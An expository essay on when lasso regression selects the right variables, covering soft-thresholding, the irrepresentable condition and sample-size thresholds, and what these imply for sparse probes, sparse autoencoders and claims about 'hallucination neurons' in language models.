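# What statistics learned about lasso variable selection and what it means for interpretability

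## The lasso and the units that interpretability selects

The lasso is a method of linear regression that sets most of its coefficients to exactly zero. Linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of input variables. The coefficients are the weights, so a variable with a zero coefficient drops out of the sum. Fitting a lasso therefore gives both a prediction and a short list of variables. Geneticists have used such lists to look for the genes that matter to a trait, and interpretability researchers now use them to look for the units in a neural network that matter to a behaviour. Since the mid-2000s, statisticians have studied whether the list can be trusted, which is a separate question from whether the predictions are good. Their answer depends heavily on how the variables correlate with one another.

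### The objective, and where the zeros come from

Suppose there are n samples and p variables. Put the outcomes in a vector y and the variables in a table X with n rows and p columns. The lasso picks the coefficient vector b that minimises

½‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖₁

The first term is half the sum of squared prediction errors. In the second, ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the analyst chooses λ, the weight on that sum.

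Robert Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996) proposed the lasso as a compromise between two older methods. Best-subset selection searches for the best small group of variables, but a small change in the data can produce a very different group. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients rather than their absolute values, is more stable but keeps every variable in the model.

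The zeros are easiest to see when the variables are orthonormal, meaning that the columns of X have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The problem then splits into p separate ones. If c is the ordinary least-squares coefficient of a variable, its lasso coefficient is the b that minimises ½(b − c)² + λ|b|. The solution is soft-thresholding:

- c − λ, if c is above λ
- 0, if c lies between −λ and λ
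- c + λ, if c is below −λ

If the least-squares coefficients are 3, 1 and 0.4 and λ = 0.5, the lasso turns them into 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The last one becomes zero because raising it slightly above zero would reduce the error term at a rate of 0.4 but increase the penalty at a rate of 0.5. A ridge penalty of λb² would give 1.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The last coefficient stays above zero because a squared penalty is almost flat there, so shrinking the coefficient all the way would add more to the error than it took off the penalty.

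When variables correlate, the coefficients no longer separate like this, but a similar rule holds. Ryan Tibshirani shows in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* that, at a lasso solution, every selected variable has an inner product with the residual y − Xb of exactly λ in absolute value, and no other variable exceeds λ. So a variable strongly related to the outcome can be left out because the selected variables already account for what it would add.

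The regularisation path shows how the coefficients change as λ varies. In the example, every coefficient is zero while λ is 3 or more. The variables then enter one at a time, as λ drops below 3, 1 and 0.4, and at λ = 0 the fit is plain least squares. When variables are correlated, a coefficient may shrink as λ falls.

Robert Tibshirani traced such a path for eight clinical measurements from men with prostate cancer. He chose the penalty with an approximate form of cross-validation, and at that penalty three measurements had non-zero coefficients: cancer volume, prostate weight, and invasion of the seminal vesicles. He then refitted the model to 200 resampled datasets. The central 90% of the refitted coefficients for prostate weight included zero, so its selection was doubtful even in a problem with only eight variables.

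### Predicting, estimating and selecting

We can judge whether a selection is right only by comparing it with a true model, usually assumed to be y = Xβ + noise, where most entries of β are zero. The support is the set of variables whose true coefficients in β are nonzero, and the selected set is those whose fitted coefficients are nonzero.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) separates three ways to score a fit against this truth: the error in its predictions, the distance between the fitted and true coefficients, and whether it has the right variables with the right signs. A fit can do well on one score and badly on another. If the true coefficients in the example above were 3, 1 and 0, the lasso would have found the correct support, but shrinkage would have biased both non-zero coefficients toward zero by 0.5. If an irrelevant variable is a near copy of a relevant one, a fit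 that uses the copy in its place can predict almost perfectly and still have the wrong support.

The guarantees differ in the same way. In Ryan Tibshirani's notes, a basic bound on prediction error, which shrinks like √(log p / n), requires almost no assumptions about the data matrix X. Estimating the coefficients at the fast rate requires small groups of columns to be far from linearly dependent. Recovering the support, the set of variables with nonzero coefficients, further requires that those coefficients not be too small and that irrelevant variables not correlate too strongly with the relevant ones (the irrepresentable condition). He calls these last assumptions "even stronger (and less believable)".

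### Neurons, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. A neuron is one coordinate of these activations, usually a unit in a feedforward layer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers with 10,240 feedforward neurons each, or 348,160 in total.

Interpretability researchers want to know how a network represents features, meaning properties such as "this text is in French". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any single neuron, and an activation vector is a sum of the directions of the features present. Superposition is the further idea that a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. In *On the Theoretical Foundation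 of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) formalise superposition by giving the directions unit length and limiting the inner product of any two. This limits the directions' coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. Under superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

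A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a label from activations. Adding the lasso penalty makes it a sparse probe, whose non-zero coefficients identify particular units.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained without labels to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by a direction and adds up the results. Each unit, called a latent, has an activation (its entry in z) and a decoder direction, and the full set of decoder directions is the dictionary. Early versions for language models minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of ‖z‖₁. Many newer ones drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z. After training, people work out what each latent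 responds to, usually by reading the texts that activate it.

### Three selection problems

When the lasso is used to predict a label, the samples are texts, the variables are neurons or latents, and the outcome is the label on each text. For yes/no labels, a logistic loss replaces the squared error and the penalty stays the same. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran a sparse probe over all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B to separate questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten from questions that it never got right. On a set of trivia questions, the probe kept nine neurons. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a procedure by Movva and colleagues that selects latents instead. A lasso or similar model picks the latents that best predict an outcome,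 and a language model then puts each one into words as a hypothesis about the texts.

One candidate for the true support is the set of units with non-zero coefficients in a regression fitted to unlimited text. But nobody built the label out of neurons, so none of the coefficients has to be exactly zero. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses a more careful criterion, under which a unit counts if it carries information about the outcome beyond the rest of its layer. If two neurons are exact copies, neither counts on its own under this criterion, because neither adds anything to the other, even though the pair does count. The paper's procedure therefore tests clusters as well as single units.

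To code one activation vector x, we keep the dictionary D fixed and find which latents make up x. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines the ideal code h as the one that minimises ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁. This is the lasso with x in place of y and D in place of X. The samples are the coordinates of the vector, and the variables are the latents. A vector with 4,096 coordinates therefore gives 4,096 samples however much text one collects, and there are normally more latents than that. An SAE's encoder approximates the answer in one pass instead of solving this regression for each input.

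The true support would be the set of features present in that one input. This makes sense only if activations are sparse sums of directions and D contains the right directions. Even then, the support may not be unique, because with more latents than coordinates, infinitely many codes produce the same vector. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the classical condition under which different codes with at most k non-zero entries always produce different vectors, which is that no set of 2k or fewer dictionary directions is linearly dependent.

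*Learning the dictionary.* Now D is unknown too, and training has to choose it together with the codes for all the activation vectors. There is no given list of variables from which to select a support. The nearest equivalent is a true dictionary, which the learned one should match apart from the order and sign of its directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that nobody can check this without access to the true concepts. But one can check whether two training runs agree, and if they disagree, at least one of them has not found the true dictionary. Nelson et al. also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well while activating different latents, so agreement on the dictionary does not settle the coding problem.

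### Whether a network has a true support

A sparse linear model has a support because the statistician assumed one. A network might instead spread a feature over many interchangeable units, and a fair amount of evidence suggests that networks often do. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) classed 85% of the neurons in two early language models, BERT and XLNet, as redundant. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked the 352,256 feedforward neurons of Llama2-7B by how well they indicated a language skill, then built probes from successive groups of 64 neurons down the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually, and even the lowest-ranked neurons beat a random baseline.

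Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, intervened on neurons instead of only reading from them. The small models in the study answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, so no unique set of neurons was responsible in those cases. Alternatives were rarer when the model was confident of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after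 seeing some of the data.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the model's predictions a great deal. The predictions changed very little when the researchers kept the six, plus four general-purpose neurons that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts, and removed the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers. The group therefore looks a lot like a support. Yet removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so even here the group is better defined than its members. Groups of this kind accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. On the other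 prompts, the computation may not be sparse in neurons, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

### Detection, localisation and control

A statement such as "these nine neurons are the hallucination neurons" therefore combines three claims that need separate evidence: detection, that the units predict the behaviour; control, that changing the units changes the behaviour; and localisation, that the network represents the behaviour in these units in particular.

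Cavus and colleagues judged that their neurons passed the tests of detection and control but failed localisation. The evidence for detection was clear. Given one question that led to a hallucination and one that didn't, the probe on the trivia set gave the first a higher hallucination score about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. The evidence for control looks weaker than their verdict suggests. Zeroing the nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large.

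Control can also be strong without any localisation. In another experiment, Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B and cut its preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the activations of the same 12 neurons with their values from questions about other countries had no effect either. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model's preference depended on that constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal was related to the particular country.

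A common test of localisation is to repeat the selection on other data and compare the selected sets. Jaccard similarity measures their agreement as the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Cavus and colleagues selected ten neurons on trivia questions and eight on biomedical ones, with four in both sets, which gives a similarity of 4/14, or 0.286. This is far above chance, since two random sets of those sizes drawn from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, but most of the neurons still changed with the dataset. Jaccard similarity also counts a neuron and its near copy as a complete mismatch, so a low value can mean that the selection is mostly noise or that it keeps finding the same signal in different neurons.

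## When the lasso finds the right variables: the irrepresentable condition

A lasso may select different neurons on different datasets simply because there is too little data. But it can also keep selecting a wrong variable however much data there is and whatever λ the analyst chooses. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens and gave the dividing line its now-standard name, the irrepresentable condition. Zou, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann, independently reached equivalent results at about the same time. Roughly, the condition limits how much of an irrelevant variable the relevant variables can together reproduce.

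### Deriving the condition

Suppose s of the p variables are relevant. Let R be the matrix of their columns, β₁ the vector of their true coefficients, and Q the matrix of the other p − s columns. Assume every column has mean zero and length one, so that inner products between columns are correlations. Then C₁₁ = RᵀR holds the correlations among the relevant variables, and C₂₁ = QᵀR holds the correlations between the irrelevant variables and the relevant ones.

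We first consider the case without noise, where y = Rβ₁ exactly. At any lasso solution, each selected variable's inner product with the residual is +λ or −λ, matching the sign of its coefficient, and no other variable's inner product exceeds λ in absolute value. We assume that the solution has the right support and signs, then look for a contradiction.

The rule for selected variables fixes the coefficients. If b₁ holds the fitted coefficients of the relevant variables, the residual is R(β₁ − b₁), and the rule becomes C₁₁(β₁ − b₁) = λ sign(β₁), where sign(β₁) replaces each coefficient by +1 or −1. If C₁₁ has an inverse, then

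b₁ = β₁ − λ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)

With orthonormal variables, this is soft-thresholding again. The data contain no noise, so the nonzero residual λ R C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁) consists entirely of signal that the shrinkage removed.

The irrelevant variables' inner products with this residual are λ C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁), and each must lie between −λ and λ. Dividing by λ gives

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1, in each entry

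Since λ has cancelled, tuning the penalty cannot make the condition hold where it fails. A smaller λ leaves a smaller residual for an irrelevant variable to fit, but it also lowers the threshold for entering the model by the same factor.

Each row of C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ contains the coefficients from an ordinary regression of one irrelevant variable on all the relevant ones. To check the condition, we flip the sign of each coefficient whose relevant variable has a negative true coefficient, then add up the row. The condition holds for every combination of true signs only if the absolute values in each row sum to less than 1.

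An irrelevant variable that the relevant ones predict well can pass this condition while one they predict less well fails. Suppose the relevant variables are uncorrelated with one another. An irrelevant variable that correlates at 0.95 with one of them and at zero with the rest has a value of 0.95, which is below 1, so it passes. Another irrelevant variable might correlate at 0.3 with each of four relevant ones. If all four have positive coefficients, its value is 1.2 and it fails, even though the four together explain 36% of its variance.

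### An example with three variables

Zhao and Yu illustrate the condition with two independent variables, X₁ and X₂, and a third built from them:

X₃ = ⅔X₁ + ⅔X₂ + ⅓ noise

All three variables have variance 1. The true coefficients are (2, 3, 0), so X₃ is irrelevant. Regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂ gives coefficients of ⅔ for both. Since the true coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are both positive, the condition's value is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, which is above 1, so the condition fails.

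We can solve this case by hand if we suppose unlimited data and no noise in y. For λ up to 2/3, the solution is

(2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ, 3λ)

so X₃ has a positive coefficient at every such λ above zero. To see why, start from (2 − λ, 3 − λ, 0), the best fit that uses only the right variables. Now give X₃ a small coefficient t and lower the other two by ⅔t each. The coefficients of X₁ and X₂ fall by 4t/3 in total while that of X₃ rises by t, so the penalty drops by λt/3. The prediction changes only through the noise part of X₃, which adds t²/18 to the error term. For small t the saving is larger than the cost, and the best t is 3λ. In effect, the lasso buys X₁ and X₂ as a bundle because the bundle is cheaper.

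The irrelevant variable, X₃, is even the first to enter the path. The inner products of X₁, X₂ and X₃ with y are 2, 3 and 10/3, so X₃ enters at λ = 10/3. The variables that generate the outcome enter later, X₂ at λ = 7/3 and X₁ at λ = 2/3. The coefficient of X₃ rises to 2 and then falls, reaching zero only at λ = 0.

If the true coefficients are instead (−2, 3, 0), the value becomes −⅔ + ⅔ = 0, and X₃ never enters. Using X₃ would still shrink the coefficient of X₂, but it would push that of X₁ further from zero, so the total penalty would not fall. Zhao and Yu ran both versions with 1,000 samples and noise in y. With (2, 3, 0), X₃ entered first and never left; with (−2, 3, 0), a suitable λ set its coefficient to zero. The correlations among the variables were the same in both versions, which differed only in the sign of X₁'s true coefficient.

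### Noise, and the strong and weak forms

Let w be the noise in y. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, repeats the derivation with w included. An irrelevant variable's inner product with the residual is now λ times its value in the condition, plus the inner product of w with the part of the variable that the relevant ones do not explain. The total still has to stay between −λ and λ. A value of exactly 1 leaves no room for the noise, so recovery needs a margin:

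|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| ≤ 1 − η, in each entry

This is the strong irrepresentable condition. Here η is positive and stays fixed as the sample size n grows, though it may differ between irrelevant variables. The weak condition requires only that each entry be below 1, so the gap below 1 may shrink to zero as n grows. If the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the distinction disappears.

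Zhao and Yu prove one theorem in each direction for a fixed set of variables. Under the strong condition, an analyst can choose λ in advance as a function of n, and the lasso will get every sign right (counting zero as a sign) with probability approaching 1. Without the weak condition, that probability does not approach 1, even if the analyst sees the whole path and picks the best λ for each dataset. Their proof also shows that if an irrelevant variable has a value of 1 or more, the lasso can get the signs right only when the noise pushes that variable in one particular direction, so the probability of success is at most one half in the limit.

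When the number of variables p grows with the sample size n, they prove only that the strong condition is sufficient. With Gaussian noise, this result holds even when p grows almost exponentially in a power of n. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) still calls the condition sufficient and "essentially necessary". A generalised version covers the logistic lasso used in probes. *Nonlinear Boosting with Multiple Testing in High-Dimensional Generalised Linear Models* (2026) compares that version with the requirements of a stagewise method, which adds variables in steps. It constructs one design where only the stagewise method finds the true model and another where only the lasso does. So when the condition fails, another method may still find the right variables in the same data.

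### How often the condition holds

The condition always holds when every pair of variables has the same positive correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 and ten relevant variables, for example, the value is 10/11, which is below the limit of 1. The condition also holds when variables are arranged in a line and their correlation decays exponentially with distance. Simulations often use this set-up, which tends to make the lasso look better than it is. If the variables fall into blocks with no correlation across blocks, the condition only has to hold within each block.

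For less tidy data, Zhao and Yu give a guarantee based on the largest absolute correlation between any two variables, which is the same quantity as the coherence of a dictionary. The strong condition holds if this is below 1/(2s − 1) by some fixed factor. With nine relevant variables (s = 9), the limit is 1/17, or about 0.06, and few real datasets have correlations that small throughout. The limit cannot be relaxed in general, because Zhao and Yu construct matrices of equal negative correlations that violate the condition as soon as the correlations reach the limit in size.

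They also measured how much the condition matters in practice. They generated 100 datasets, each with 100 samples and 32 variables, five of them relevant, with coefficients 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The condition held in 33 of the datasets. For each dataset, they redrew the noise 1,000 times and searched the entire lasso path for a fit with the right signs. Such a fit almost always existed when the margin exceeded 0.2 and almost never when the condition's value was above 1.3. The success rate changed fastest near a value of 1. The noise variance was only 0.1, so noise alone does not explain the failures.

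In another simulation, they drew 1,000 random correlation matrices of each size and counted how many satisfied the strong condition, assuming all the true coefficients were positive.

| Variables (p) | One eighth relevant | One quarter relevant | One half relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 72.7% | 33.8% |
| 16 | 93.7% | 44.9% | 8.9% |
| 32 | 83.1% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
| 64 | 68.6% | 4.3% | 0% |
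| 128 | 43.0% | under 1% | 0% |
| 256 | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |

These matrices look like the correlations that p unrelated variables would show in a sample of size p. Although the correlations are all accidental, they are enough to make the lasso fail at the larger sizes. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) likewise argues that the condition becomes restrictive in high dimensions, and that this explains why the lasso tends to select many irrelevant variables.

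### How large the coefficients and the sample must be

The irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant variables out of the model, but it does not prevent the lasso from dropping relevant ones. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) makes this clear by treating false positives and false negatives separately. Shrinkage shifts the relevant coefficients by λ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁), and any coefficient that is too small relative to this shift drops out or changes sign. In the version with coefficients (−2, 3, 0), X₁ drops out once λ reaches 2.

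With noise, the smallest relevant coefficient must be even larger. *Counterfactual Operator Relevance for PDE Discovery* (2025) gives a sufficient size: the sum of λ and the largest inner product between the noise and a relevant variable, multiplied by the largest row sum of absolute values in C₁₁⁻¹. This row sum is 1 for uncorrelated variables and becomes large when the relevant variables are nearly linearly dependent.

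The analyst cannot make λ tiny, because λη has to exceed whatever the noise contributes to the irrelevant variables. Suppose there are 1,000 samples and 10,000 variables, and the noise has standard deviation 1. In the units of the worked example, the largest chance inner product between the noise and a variable is then about 0.14. If the irrelevant variables are uncorrelated with the relevant ones, η is 1 and a λ slightly above 0.14 is enough. If η is 0.1, λ may have to be nearly ten times as large, and the lasso then misses any isolated relevant variable with a coefficient below about 1.4.

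Accidental correlations fade as the sample grows, which gives a formula for how much data the lasso needs. Let all the variables be independent and Gaussian, so that their true correlations are zero. In a sample of size n, an irrelevant variable's value in the condition still varies around zero, with a variance of about s/(n − s − 1). The largest of p − s such values lies roughly √(2 log(p − s)) standard deviations from zero, where log is the natural logarithm. This stays below 1 if

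n > 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

Wainwright proves that this is a sharp threshold for large problems. The lasso fails for every λ when there are fewer samples than this, but with more, a suitable λ recovers the support with probability approaching 1, provided the relevant coefficients are not too small. In his simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, the success rate rose steeply around the predicted sample size, and more steeply in the larger problems. The formula also explains the bottom row of the table, where the matrices correspond to a sample size of only 256. With 32 relevant variables out of 256, the threshold is about 380 samples.

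The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so extra candidates add little to it. If the 348,160 feedforward neurons of Gemma 3 4B were independent and nine were relevant to an outcome, about 240 samples would be enough. Doubling the number of neurons would add only about a dozen samples, while doubling the number of relevant neurons would roughly double the requirement. But neurons are not independent, and correlation can greatly increase the number of samples needed. For correlated Gaussian variables, Wainwright multiplies the main term, 2s log(p − s), by a factor that includes 1/ε², where ε is the margin in a version of the condition that covers every combination of signs. Halving that margin quadruples the sample size at which his theorem guarantees success. He also gives a smaller factor below which the lasso must fail, and the theorem doesn't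 determine what happens between the two. Even when neighbouring variables correlate at only 0.1, the factors are about 0.46 and 1.84.

Noise also limits how dense the support can be. Suppose n is a fixed fraction of p. Without noise, minimising ‖b‖₁ among the coefficient vectors that fit the data exactly can recover a support whose size is a small fixed fraction of p. Wainwright shows that with noise, the lasso can only recover a support of size at most on the order of p/log p, which is a shrinking fraction of p as p grows.

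### Keeping the relevant variables among others

The set of variables the lasso selects can be useful even if it includes a moderate number of irrelevant ones, as long as it contains every relevant one. Shortening the list in this way is called screening. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (Meinshausen and Yu, 2009) shows that the lasso often still screens successfully when the irrepresentable condition fails.

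Their main assumption is that no small group of columns comes too close to linear dependence. For a fixed set of variables, it is enough that the limiting correlation matrix has an inverse, which the three-variable example easily satisfies. They then bound the sum of squared differences between the fitted and true coefficients. In the simplest case, with a suitable λ, this sum is at most a constant times σ² s log p / n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

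The bound on the squared distance implies screening. Omitting a relevant variable whose true coefficient is 2 would alone add 4 to the squared distance, so if the bound is below 4, the lasso must select that variable. The lasso can still select irrelevant variables, but only with small coefficients, and in the simplest case the total number of variables it selects is at most a constant multiple of s. If the relevant coefficients are large enough, an analyst can then remove the irrelevant variables by discarding every variable whose fitted coefficient is below a cut-off.

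In the three-variable example, λ = 0.1 gives (1.7, 2.7, 0.3). All the relevant variables have nonzero coefficients, and a cut-off of 1 removes X₃. At λ = 0.6 the solution is (0.2, 1.2, 1.8), and the same cut-off would discard X₁ and keep X₃, which now has the largest coefficient. At λ = 1 the solution is (0, 0.8, 1.8). The lasso has dropped X₁, so even screening fails. Success therefore depends on choosing λ well, but the theorem gives little help with this because the right value depends on the noise level and on properties of the correlation matrix that are hard to compute. Meinshausen and Yu take the practical message to be that some value of λ along the path works.

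They tried this on a problem from astronomy, telling apart two signals of nearly equal frequency. The variables were sine waves at closely spaced frequencies, and the outcome was the sum of two of them plus noise, measured at 200 points in time. A wave halfway between the two true frequencies resembled both and violated the condition. The lasso selected it at every λ, even without noise. But it also selected the two true frequencies with high probability, and when the noise was low and λ well chosen, their coefficients were much larger than the halfway wave's.

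*The sparsity and bias of the Lasso selection in high-dimensional linear regression* (2008) likewise shows that the size and bias of the selected model can be controlled without the irrepresentable condition. Such results matter because, as *Thresholded Lasso for high dimensional variable selection* (2023) points out, we cannot expect conditions of this kind always to hold in practice. Applied to a network, a screening result would support the claim that the selected neurons include the relevant ones, but not that every selected neuron is relevant. Even screening fails if two neurons are exact copies, because no amount of data can show which of them carries the coefficient.

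### Why nobody can check the condition first

Computing C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁) requires knowing which variables are relevant and the signs of their coefficients, which is what the lasso is used to find. In *Sharp Thresholds for High-Dimensional and Noisy Sparsity Recovery*, Wainwright (2009) turns the derivation into a four-step test of whether the lasso succeeds, but notes that the test is useful only in proofs because its first step is to fit a lasso on the true support.

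Checking every possible support is infeasible at realistic sizes, since there are about 2 × 10⁴⁴ ways to choose nine neurons out of 348,160. The bound on the largest correlation avoids this search and needs only a guess at s, but it is so strict that we learn very little when it isn't met. *A critical review of LASSO and its derivatives for variable selection* (2020) also concludes that such conditions are hard to verify, especially with many variables.

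Testing the condition on the variables the lasso selects is unreliable, because the condition can hold for the wrong set. In the three-variable example, the lasso at λ = 1 selects X₂ and X₃, both with positive coefficients. If we treat that pair as the support, the value for the excluded variable X₁ is 0.4, well below the limit of 1. But the pair is not the true support, for which the value is 4/3 and the condition fails.

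The remaining option is a method that does not depend on the condition. Searching all subsets of variables with a suitable criterion finds the support in the limit, but is infeasible beyond a modest number of variables. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) points to the adaptive lasso, which penalises each variable by a different amount, and to a newer method called UniLasso. Its own procedure uses the ordinary lasso, which still requires the condition, because both alternatives generally need a second stage of fitting and so take more computation. Stability selection instead repeats the selection on many resampled datasets. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) adds a step that first transforms the variables so that they no longer correlate. The proof that this step satisfies the condition assumes the variables are ordered so that each relevant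 variable comes before the irrelevant ones that correlate with it, so the analyst again needs to know something about the support in advance.

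## Sparse probes on correlated neurons

Suppose that neuron A predicts a label, and that neuron B is a near copy of A, with a correlation of 0.95, that adds no further information about the label. This case satisfies the irrepresentable condition, so with enough data the lasso can select A and leave B out. With a realistic amount of data, noise can make the lasso select B first, and the probe's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. Say there are 400 samples, both neurons have variance 1, A's true coefficient is 0.3 and the noise has standard deviation 1. In about one dataset in six, B has the larger inner product with the label and enters the lasso path before A. If A has ten such near copies, each differing from it in its own way, A enters first only about one time in six.

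Sparse probes face this problem with hundreds of thousands of neurons at once. Machine-learning papers call the lasso's penalty L1 and ridge regression's L2.

### Earlier probes of single neurons

Some early studies allowed for overlap between neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) combined L1 and L2 penalties because neurons work in groups.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) described two other problems. The neurons it studied were the 768 coordinates of a word's representation in multilingual BERT, not feedforward units. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe predicted from the top few. Antverg and Belinkov instead paired each ranking with two classifiers, across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.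 In about half of the combinations, one classifier could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. High accuracy can therefore come from a strong classifier rather than a good choice of neurons.

A network also may not use the information a probe finds. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in an early layer left the model's error rate unchanged. Moving neurons toward their average values for a different label was much more effective at changing the output. When Antverg and Belinkov did this to 50 neurons for Spanish gender, 37% of the predictions became the same word in the other gender, while zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking produced none. They had ranked the neurons by the difference between class averages. That ranking was usually worse than the two probe-based rankings for prediction, but in most cases it was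 the best for changing the output.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, turned sparse probing into a general protocol for feedforward neurons. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, and they varied k to see how few were enough. They tested more than 100 features, such as "this text is in French", in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To save computation, they first cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons whose average activations differed most between classes. They then compared several ways of choosing k of these neurons, including taking the largest coefficients of an L1 probe, and fitted a new classifier on each chosen set.

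The choice of method made little difference. With one neuron, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect classifier) was 0.832 for the difference between averages and 0.818 for L1. With eight neurons, L1 scored slightly higher, 0.906 to 0.890, and eight random neurons scored 0.755. Very different ways of choosing neurons can produce probes of almost the same quality, so a probe's quality is poor evidence that its neurons are special.

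Gurnee and colleagues warned that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons that are redundant in its dataset. They also looked for a "falsehood" neuron, using true and false completions of factual statements, but didn't find one. In the best layer, accuracy kept rising until it reached 90% with about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that even this probe was detecting the model's confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood.

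### How the H-Neuron probe works

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that a very small set of neurons predicts hallucinations, meaning answers that sound plausible but are false. They had a model answer many trivia questions from TriviaQA ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. Another model, GPT-4o, then marked the tokens (words or pieces of words) that contained the answer.

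For each token, they measured every neuron's contribution to its layer:

contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the feedforward layer's output vector and hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j alone. The score measures how much a neuron adds but not in what direction, so two neurons with equal scores may move the output in different directions. The scores of all neurons in a layer also have the same denominator, so they tend to rise together when the layer's total output is small. This may add to the correlations between them.

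Each response supplied two samples, one averaging the neurons' contributions over the answer tokens and the other averaging them over the remaining tokens. Gao and colleagues labeled the answer-token samples from false responses 1 and all other samples 0, to make the probe less likely to select neurons that respond to answers in general. (The paper's formula for the labels swaps true and false answers, but the surrounding text makes the intended labels clear.) They then fitted an L1 logistic regression with one variable per neuron to the 4,000 samples, 1,000 of which were positive. They kept the neurons with positive coefficients, whose larger contributions raise the predicted chance of a hallucination, and named them H-Neurons.

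They chose the penalty by maximising the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second term favours sets that the model can lose without answering worse. That is sensible for someone who wants to switch the neurons off safely, but the size of the set then partly reflects this aim. Good performance after suppression is also not independent evidence about what the neurons do, because the penalty was chosen partly to produce it.

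### Detection in six models

For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They tested both sets of classifiers on new trivia questions, general web questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that do not exist. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the figure for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Non-existent things |
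|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

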